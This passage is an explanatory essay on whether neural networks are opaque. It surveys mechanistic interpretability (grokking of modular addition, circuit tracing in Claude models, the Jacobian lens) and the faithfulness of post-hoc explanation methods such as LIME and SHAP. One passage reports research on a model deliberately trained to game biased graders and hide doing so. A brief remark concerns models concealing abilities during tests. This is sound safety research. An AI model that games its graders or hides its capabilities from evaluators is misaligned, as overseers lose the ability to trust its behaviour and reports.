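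Investigators could also track how much of a model's behaviour remains unexplained as they do more work. Suppose one team cannot account for 40% of a model's answers after a year, 20% after two years and 10% after four. A second team, studying another model, goes from 40% to 38% to 37.5% over the same period. The second model is the better candidate for opacity, because extra effort has almost stopped helping. But the second team may only have reached the limit of its methods, as scholars of Linear B had before Ventris deciphered it.

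The measure also has to be the right one. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders left only 29% of the activity unexplained when judged by how well they rebuilt it, but most of them missed over 90% of the features. A more informative measure would be how often an explanation correctly predicts what the network will do with new kinds of input, or after someone removes a part.

For systems that people build on purpose, mathematicians can sometimes offer stronger evidence of opacity than a record of failed attempts to understand them. If cryptographers' assumptions hold, no practical method, including any not yet invented, can reliably tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled by a particular procedure. This guarantee doesn't extend to other tasks or to programs built in other ways. To apply it to a language model, someone would first have to show that training had produced such a scrambled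 program.

### Opaque when, to which tools, and for what?

None of this evidence supports calling a system opaque without qualification. Such a claim needs to include a date, because methods improve, and the methods used, because the same chip can be hard to understand with one set of tools and easy with another. It also needs to include what would have counted as an adequate explanation.

People set very different standards for understanding a system. Jonas and Kording cite the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's proposal that someone understands a system when they can fix it. A stricter test is whether they can describe one part so accurately that an artificial replacement would work in its place. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio asked for still more, namely an account of what problem the system solves, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. A technician who repairs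 a games console by swapping circuit boards meets Lazebnik's standard, perhaps without knowing anything about the processor's algorithm.

Williams and colleagues argue that the right standard for an explanation depends on its purpose. A company that wants to stop a model from giving out home addresses may need to know only which internal features to suppress. A regulator who wants to know whether the model conceals its abilities during tests needs to know much more about how the model chooses its answers.

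Apparently conflicting verdicts on whether a system is opaque can both be true once they specify who is trying to understand it and with what methods. The neuroscience methods that Jonas and Kording applied to the MOS 6502 microprocessor in 2017 did not reveal how it carries out instructions, although its designers could have explained this as soon as they finished it.

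## What attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks have found

If people can fully understand even one trained network, training does not always make a network truly opaque. Large language models might still be truly opaque, because they are much larger and do far more. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, started with networks that perform a single arithmetic operation and have since moved on to commercial chatbots, but their explanations of the small networks are much more complete.

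### A network that adds by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, where counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others, as if it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right too. It had learned a general method that nobody had programmed into it.

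The method treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

1. *Turn each number into an angle.* Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle A by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°.
2. *Combine the angles.* Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total:

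cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

Here they come to 0.5 and 0.87, which correspond to an angle of 60°, or two o'clock. Going past twelve needs no special treatment, because 420° and 60° are the same direction.

3. *Score every possible answer.* If an answer sits at angle C, its score is

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C

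Two o'clock scores 1, three o'clock scores 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network picks the answer with the highest score. Because cos C and sin C are fixed for each answer, the network can compute these scores with a weighted sum.

On a single circle with 113 positions, neighbouring answers would score almost the same. The network avoids this by using five circles at once. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of the way round the others. Nanda and colleagues call these numerators the key frequencies. On the first circle alone, an answer that is 8 too high would score 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, which is almost a full turn. If all five circles count equally, that answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

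### How they checked the explanation

Repeating patterns in the weights and activity gave the first clue. When the researchers separated the output weights into waves of different frequencies, almost nothing was left outside the five key ones. They then looked at the signals that those weights read. At frequency 14, the signal for the cosine of the total was close to

44.6 · cos A · cos B − 43.6 · sin A · sin B

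The trigonometric identity requires the two numbers to be equal, and they nearly are.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the network and measuring its loss on the task.

| Change | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of the output at the five key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
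| Remove the ten sine and cosine signals that the output weights read | 5.27 |

Without those ten signals, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of about 4.73. Removing everything that the explanation leaves out made the network perform slightly better, which suggests that the researchers had not missed a second method. But 79 of the hidden units did not fit the formulas well enough to be replaced.

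Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers detect learning that didn't show in the network's answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its performance on new pairs hardly changed. But when they removed the key frequencies from its output at different points in this period, its performance on the training pairs fell further the later they did this, because the network was gradually coming to rely on the circles. The sudden improvement on new pairs came later, as a penalty on large weights gradually removed what the network had memorised.

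This case is about as favourable to reverse engineering as any. The researchers could test every possible input, and mathematicians already had the concepts needed to describe the answer, but the analysis still took a lot of work by hand.

### The same sum by another method

Other networks can learn to do the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms.

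One alternative, nicknamed the pizza algorithm, takes the midpoint of the two positions instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 9 and 5, 8 and 6, and 11 and 3 all add up to two o'clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of the third lies in the direction of 1, at the other end of the same line through the centre. This line identifies the answer. The pair 10 and 4 also adds up to two o'clock, but these numbers are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line and does not identify the answer. A network that works this way has to rely on another circle, where the two numbers are not opposite.

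As with the two alarms, an investigator can't tell which method is being used from the right answers alone, but could by checking whether the internal signal gets weaker for numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also proposes that the different mechanisms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, researchers could use it to understand many of these networks together, but they would still need each network's details to predict the effect of removing a particular part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds a mathematical account of why training reliably produces these frequencies from random starting weights, so for this one task, researchers are beginning to understand how the mechanism arises as well as how it works.

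### Tracing the steps in a language model

Nobody can test every input to a language model, and its features are distributed over many hidden units, probably because it represents more concepts than it has units. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a way to work around this by drawing an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to the model's next word.

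A transformer contains attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of ordinary hidden units, which process the information at each word. The researchers first replace the hidden-unit layers with a second network, trained to imitate them using features that are easier to label. Training penalises inaccurate imitation and too much activity, so only a small fraction of the features are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at a time.

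This replacement is an imperfect surrogate model. For a smaller 18-layer language model, the largest replacement chose the same next word as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded words that the original predicted easily. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections for the replacement's errors and hold attention fixed at the original's values. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt, and the corrections remain unexplained.

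Next, the researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of its link to the later one

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A program removes the less important links, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones together.

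The graph is still only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen some of the features in that model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence or identified the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

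The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it was using the intermediate step. The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

Ameisen and colleagues found two paths that the model used to add 36 and 59. One worked out the last digit from 6 and 9, and the other estimated the size of the total. Together they gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have led to 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, but knowing about them was not enough to predict every result.

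Researchers mislabelled features even in arithmetic. From examples of text alone, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to a 6 and a 9 being added and would not have responded to 7 + 8. They could correct the label because they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can test every possible input for a feature that seems to stand for something like "a harmful request".

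### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying, and they say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure does not measure how much of the model they understand. Some of the failures have known causes, so the other prompts may still be explainable.

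Attention is one of the things the graph does not explain. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model is likely to continue with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one, but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers had already explained this in simpler models, where certain attention units attend to whatever came after the previous "Aunt". In this case the new method revealed less than an older one. The same gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model chose option B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model determined that 1945 was the right year.

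The replacement also needs corrections to match the original, and these corrections are unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malicious software with scrambled letters, corrections made up almost all the activity at the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. They call such activity "dark matter".

Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active for all twelve. Larger replacements imitated the model better but tended to divide concepts more finely.

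Finally, a replacement can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original's. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged greatly over further layers. This is a bigger problem than an occasional wrong word, because the method is meant to find the original's mechanism.

### Trouble with sparse autoencoders

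The replacement model is related to the sparse autoencoder, which for several years was the field's main tool for finding internal features. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than *linear probes* on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe is a single weighted sum of a model's internal activity, which researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property. The team said it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

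Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders had looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but methods that didn't use them gave similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

These comparisons are better evidence about which tool to use than about whether networks are opaque. A probe can detect harmful intent without showing how the model recognised that intent or uses the information. The probe's success even suggests that some important information inside the model is easy to read. The test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial features is a bigger problem for reverse engineering, because researchers can't work out how the parts fit together using a tool that misses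 most of them.

DeepMind's interpretability team later made a broader shift to what it calls a "pragmatic" approach. The team chooses particular safety problems, measures progress on test tasks and prefers the simplest method that works, instead of trying to reverse-engineer models completely. This is a judgement about how to spend researchers' time, so a complete account of a model's mechanism could still be possible.

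### Is the whole aim a mistake?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of work in the field have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because it rests on the flawed assumption that people can break a complex model down into mechanisms they can follow. They would rather begin with large-scale patterns in a model's activity, much as a meteorologist studies storms without following every molecule.

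Their article cites DeepMind's decision as evidence. One version of the article says the company had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but the announcement by Smith and colleagues covered only fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

"Failed to provide insight" is also too strong. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds, and Lindsey and colleagues correctly predicted that replacing Texas with California would change the answer to Sacramento. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that these are isolated examples, chosen because they worked, and that nobody has come close to explaining a whole language model this way. That is true, and it is a good reason to doubt that more such examples will ever add up to a complete account.

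Starting with larger patterns can still be a way to understand the mechanism. If "the model identifies the state before it names the capital" accurately describes what happens inside, it is a mechanistic account, though not a detailed one. The assumption that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize is most doubtful if it means that people must explain a model from its smallest parts up.

Another reply is that probes work best when researchers know what to look for, while a method that finds features without labels may reveal something unexpected. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to please automated graders with known biases and to hide that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever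 the subject, but in only one of 100 comparable texts that were not laid out as conversations. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. They already knew about the biases, which made the feature easier to recognise, but a probe for the biases would not have shown how they led to the extra verse.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the optimistic case in an essay the month before the article appeared. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote his hope for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. An MRI scan can reveal a tumour without explaining how the brain thinks, so such a tool could exist and still leave much of a model's mechanism unexplained.

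### Words inside a model that it has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic reported results on newer models, using a method that reads only part of what happens inside them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal activity that makes a model more likely to write a particular word, either immediately or later. They work out how a slight change in activity at one layer affects the final layer, and average this effect over 1,000 varied texts. They can then score every word the model knows:

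word scores = output weights × average effect on the final layer × activity at this layer

(The full method also rescales the result.) The words with the highest scores roughly describe what the activity represents. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

The researchers tested the lens with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

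The lens can also show several steps in order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. As the calculation passed through its layers, 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 and then 49.

These word patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activity at any layer, but they have a large effect on this kind of reasoning. In a further experiment, the researchers used a different method to find how models represented the intermediate concepts, then split each representation into the part that the lens could read, which made up about 10% to 15% of it, and the remainder. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from influencing the word patterns, swapping it worked in only 6% of trials.

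Other abilities hardly depend on the word patterns. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern inside the model with the "French" one. When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length although no numbers appeared in the lens. The numbers did appear when the researchers asked it how long the lines were.

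So the lens can reveal an intermediate step that people couldn't learn from the answer, but it leaves a lot unexplained. It shows that "spider" came before "8", but not how the model got from "the animal that spins webs" to "spider". It can only name concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in a variety of questions, the answer changed as predicted in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 with a stronger swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

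*J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an openly available model. This is a useful start, but much less than an independent test of the main claims. The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, and they discuss Claude in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Whether Claude is conscious is a separate question from whether people can understand how it works.

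### Is the unexplained part shrinking?

One reading of this record is that better tools are steadily removing opacity. In 2023 researchers could explain a one-layer network that did one kind of sum. Two years later they could trace some of the steps in a commercial language model, and by 2026 they could change intermediate steps in more capable models and often predict the new answer. Larger models were not always harder to study. These changes worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its internal features across languages than a smaller model did, so larger models may sometimes be better organized internally.

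The rival reading is that part of the mechanism always remains unexplained, and that this part grows as models do. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model and used over two and a half times as many at once, yet its error in imitating the original was nearly twice as large, at about 22% against 11.5%. The July 2026 results could also make progress look greater than it is, because they concern the part of the model that is easiest to put into words.

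Both readings could be right, because one may be about the share of a model that people can't explain and the other about the amount. Suppose researchers can explain 80 of the 100 mechanisms in one model, and later 900 of the 1,000 in a larger one. The unexplained share has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the number of unexplained mechanisms has risen from 20 to 100. Researchers would be better able to explain how a typical answer comes about, but to rule out a single dangerous mechanism, they would have to search five times as many unexplained mechanisms.

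The published figures can't show which of these is happening, because they measure different things. The 50% for the replacement model refers to matching the next word, the "quarter" to how satisfied the researchers were, and the 70% to swapping one concept for another. A fair comparison would give researchers the same amount of time with models of different sizes, score their predictions the same way, and repeat this every year with new tools.

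A growing amount of unexplained mechanism would not alone be evidence of true opacity, since companies may simply be building models faster than anyone can study them. It would be more worrying if the same behaviour kept resisting very different methods. The gap around attention does not yet seem to fit that pattern, because Ameisen and colleagues know why their graphs leave it out, and an older method can already explain the Aunt Sally case.

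## How post-hoc methods work and how faithful they are

Most post-hoc methods systematically change a model's input and observe how the output changes, so people can use them without being able to trace how the model reached its answer. These methods work on any model that people can run, even if its owner keeps the weights secret. It is harder to establish how *faithful* the resulting explanations are, meaning how well they match what the model actually does.

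### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. LIME builds a surrogate model for one input at a time, because a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum over a small enough range, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The procedure for an input x is:

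1. Divide x into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
2. Make copies of x with random parts removed, and run the original model f on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight, π(z), that is larger the closer z is to x.
4. Find the weighted sum g, using at most K parts, that comes closest to the original's outputs.

"Closest" means that g makes this total as small as possible:

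sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

The number σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and a large coefficient means that the corresponding part of the input mattered.

In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. For one message, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

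LIME does less well on the two-sensor alarm. Suppose only the first sensor is on, so the alarm rings, and LIME's copies of this input change one sensor, both or neither. Each sensor's coefficient shows how much keeping its current reading matters.

| Weight of a copy with one sensor changed | Weight of the copy with both changed | Coefficient for each sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.5 |
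| 1/9 | 1/81 | 0.8 |

Although the alarm is the same in every row, an investigator who chooses a large σ will report that neither sensor matters, while one who chooses a small σ will report that both matter a great deal.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x. The choice of parts can also rule out the right explanation. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", removing patches won't reveal that it is responding to the colour of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and showing users the result. This would help with the alarm, where g gives −0.125 for the copy with both sensors changed, but the true output is 1 (middle row of the table).

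LIME makes its copies at random, so a second run can also give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method "fairly robust" to this because it gives little weight to distant copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

### Shapley values: dividing up the output

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to their contributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies them to models under the name SHAP. The players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its average output.

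Let v(S) be the average output when we know only the features in a group S. If there are M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Suppose we reveal the features one at a time and note how much the expected output changes when we reveal feature i. The fraction makes the Shapley value the average of that change over every possible order.

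For the alarm, suppose all four combinations of sensor readings are equally likely.

| What we know | Average output when the readings are 1, 0 | Average output when the readings are 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First sensor only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second sensor only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both sensors | 1 | 0 |

With readings of 1 and 0, revealing the first sensor doesn't change the expected output, and revealing the second raises it by 0.5. Each sensor comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets an average of +0.25. Adding both to the baseline of 0.5 gives 1, the actual output. With readings of 1 and 1, each sensor gets −0.25, and adding both to the baseline gives 0.

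These numbers are the same for networks A and B because the calculation uses only their outputs. They also don't include the rule "ring if the sensors disagree". The first sensor is on in both cases, but it gets +0.25 in one and −0.25 in the other, with no explanation for the change of sign. Someone who saw the values for all four cases could work out the rule, but they could do so just as easily from the four outputs.

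Shapley values do distinguish the networks if an investigator asks about the wiring fault that makes both sensors read 0.5. If the computer replaces an unknown reading with 0 or 1 at equal odds, each sensor gets a Shapley value of +0.25 in network A and −0.25 in network B. But the investigator has to think of the fault first, and running both networks on it would also show that they differ.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up a number for each feature, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

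- *Local accuracy:* the baseline and the features' values add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness:* a feature that is absent from the input gets 0.
- *Consistency:* if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its value does not fall.

LIME's usual settings can violate these properties. In the middle row of the LIME table, the surrogate gives 0.875 for the original input, where the alarm's output is 1. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's procedure would produce Shapley values if it weighted the copies differently. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three would get a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two would get 1/8. A copy that keeps one feature would then count as much as a copy that keeps three, so the weights would no longer favour copies close to the original.

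The theorem doesn't specify what it means to "know only" some of the features. For example, an alarm might ring whenever the first of two sensors is on and ignore the second, in a building where the two sensors always agree. When both are on, each sensor gets +0.25 if learning the second reading counts as learning the first. If the computer varies the readings separately, the first sensor gets +0.5 and the second gets 0. Only this second set of scores describes what the alarm uses.

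Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the way that gives credit to both sensors. To make the calculation easier, though, they often assume that features are independent, which gives all the credit to the first sensor. This assumption can also mean running a model on impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The exact calculation needs v(S) for every group of features, and 30 features form more than a billion groups, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

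### Counterfactuals and saliency maps

A bank could tell a rejected applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been £2,000 higher." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explanations of this kind. In its simplest form, a counterfactual explanation solves this problem:

among all inputs x′ that give the desired outcome, find the one with the smallest distance(x, x′)

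Someone has to choose how to measure distance, and so decide whether £2,000 of income is a bigger change than another year of credit history. There may also be more than one nearest answer. When only the alarm's first sensor is on, either switching it off or switching on the second will stop the ringing. An explanation that mentions only one of these changes is true but incomplete.

Networks A and B have the same counterfactuals on the four proper inputs, but their counterfactuals differ if the sensors can give readings between 0 and 1 and the alarm stops when the output falls to 0.5. If the readings start at 1 and 0, the smallest change that stops B's alarm is to lower the first to 0.75 and raise the second to 0.25. Network A would still output 1 after that change, because the readings add up to 1. Stopping A's alarm takes a larger change, such as raising the second reading to 0.5.

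A basic saliency map uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and many maps show only the size of this slope. Suppose the alarm's sensors read 0.9 and 0. A small increase in the second reading raises network A's output and lowers network B's by the same amount, so a map showing only sizes would look identical for both.

Rudin similarly argues that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph's map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "flute". Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label can therefore make both the method and the network look better than they are.

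### Random networks and rival explanations

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, which should change any map that reflects what the network learned. Plain gradient maps did change, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same picture even with the later layers randomised. The researchers also noted that many maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained classifier. An outline of a dog can look like a good explanation of the label "dog" because people already know where the dog is.

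Passing this test shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map may still misrepresent them. A method that fails the test can't be used to check what a network learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found the same problem with the scores for sparse autoencoders.

Another test is whether different methods agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared the features that several methods, including LIME and SHAP, ranked as most important for the same predictions. The methods often disagreed, and the practitioners they consulted had no principled way to choose between them.

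Two post-hoc methods can disagree and both be faithful to the model. Suppose a lender's model adds two points to an applicant's score for every £1,000 of income. LIME would give income a positive coefficient for everyone, because more income always raises the score. Lundberg and Lee show that in a model like this, with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so income would get a Shapley value of 0 for an applicant with exactly average income. LIME's coefficient describes what would happen if the applicant's income changed, while the Shapley value describes how the applicant compares with other people. A user who sees only a chart headed "importance" can't tell which of these it shows. People who control a model can also manipulate its explanations.

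### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

Applicants often want to know what would happen if one of their features changed. Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (PNAS, 2024), prove that some well-known methods can fail completely at answering this. The theorems make three assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, so the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline.
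- The method is *linear*, so if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The model could be any member of a moderately rich family, which includes ordinary neural networks.

SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular technique, both satisfy the assumptions about the method. Using their scores alone to infer how a model behaves near an input is not guaranteed to work better than random guessing. The same is true of using the scores to find out whether a model relies on a misleading feature, or to tell people how to get a different decision.

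Suppose two lending models use only income, and both have an average score of 0.5. An applicant who earns £40,000 gets 0.8 from each, so completeness requires both explanations to attribute +0.3 to income. But one model's score may keep rising with income, while the other's peaks at £35,000 and then falls. The +0.3 is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show whether a pay rise would help the applicant.

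The theorems depend on the assumption about the family of models. If the applicant knew that the score was a simple weighted sum, and that their income was above average, a positive Shapley value would mean that a higher income would raise the score. The theorems also concern only the worst case, so they don't show that SHAP misleads people about every neural network. And they don't cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the output.

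Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out how a pay rise would affect an applicant's result, one would run the model with a higher income. This is much the same as asking for a counterfactual, and it gives the answer directly instead of as a score that someone has to interpret.

In 2026, Leonelli argued that post-hoc explanations are unstable, meaning that two almost identical inputs can get very different explanations even when the prediction is the same. Leonelli called this a structural result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one, and cited a 2018 study as evidence.

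But sometimes the instability is in the model. Network A outputs 0.98 whether both sensors read 0.49 or both read 0.51, but a small increase in either reading raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. An explanation based on slopes would correctly reverse completely between these two inputs, and a steadier explanation would be less faithful. Leonelli has a stronger argument that an institution which needs to give consistent reasons can't rely on explanations like these, whatever the cause of the change.

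### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, leaving no need for the original. She adds that if an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are incorrect, and people who can't tell which ones can't trust any of them.

A surrogate can match a model on most cases overall but on far fewer within a particular group. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with a bank's model on 100 of 1,000 applicants, and all 100 are among the 200 borderline cases. It matches the model on 90% of all applicants, but on only half of the borderline ones, who are the most likely to ask for an explanation.

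Rudin's argument applies to surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model, but not to every statement about a model, because a statement can be incomplete without being false. For example, "The alarm would have stopped if the second sensor had come on" is completely faithful to network A but far from a full description of it. An explanation can also match a model's outputs without being faithful, as networks A and B show.

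Rudin makes this last point with the COMPAS score. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a formula that doesn't include race. Rudin thinks this may be what happened. Even if ProPublica's model had predicted the scores accurately, it would not have shown which features COMPAS used.

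Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, go further and call these explanations "insincere-by-design". They imagine a law school that uses a small neural network to admit students based only on their test scores and undergraduate grades. On a graph, the boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. The school explains its decisions with a straight line that follows the curve closely near a test score of 165. At 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. An applicant who used the line to plan her next year would be misled.

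The school could draw a new line near each applicant, as LIME does. Babic and Cohen reply that this exposes the insincerity of the explanations. A line that correctly explains one rejection would have admitted someone else whom the network rejected. If the two applicants compared their explanations, they would find that the school had given them different rules.

They would have a good complaint if the school had presented either line as *the* rule. But a curve has different slopes in different places, so two local descriptions can differ and both be accurate. If the school had checked the fit, it could sincerely say, "For applicants with scores between 163 and 167, this line is within 0.05 of the grade you need."

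Babic and Cohen also compare explanation methods to a judge's clerk. A prisoner asks why he was denied parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives that as the reason. The clerk could just as easily have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. According to Babic and Cohen, an algorithm can't distinguish between these two explanations.

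This is a fair criticism of a surrogate fitted only to past decisions, and of the version of SHAP that gives credit to a sensor the alarm ignores. It is less fair as a criticism of LIME and counterfactuals, because they involve experiments. The clerk can't ask the judge to decide the same case again with a different T-shirt, but an investigator with access to a model can run that test, and will find that the colour makes no difference if the model doesn't use it.

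Babic and Cohen say that people who ask for a reason want the one that produced the decision. They are responding to Gillian Hadfield's argument that a bank could justify refusing a loan with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if the algorithm relied on something else. If someone turns you down for a date because you are under six feet tall and then dates a shorter person, it is no comfort that height would have been an acceptable reason. A justification like Hadfield's may be enough for the bank to defend its decision, but it can't tell the applicant what to change or reveal that the algorithm relied on something illegal.

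### Explanations as idealised models

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc methods by comparing them to models in science. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he calls the rationalization objection roughly as follows:

- An explanation model computes a different function from the original.
- It is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives different predictions.
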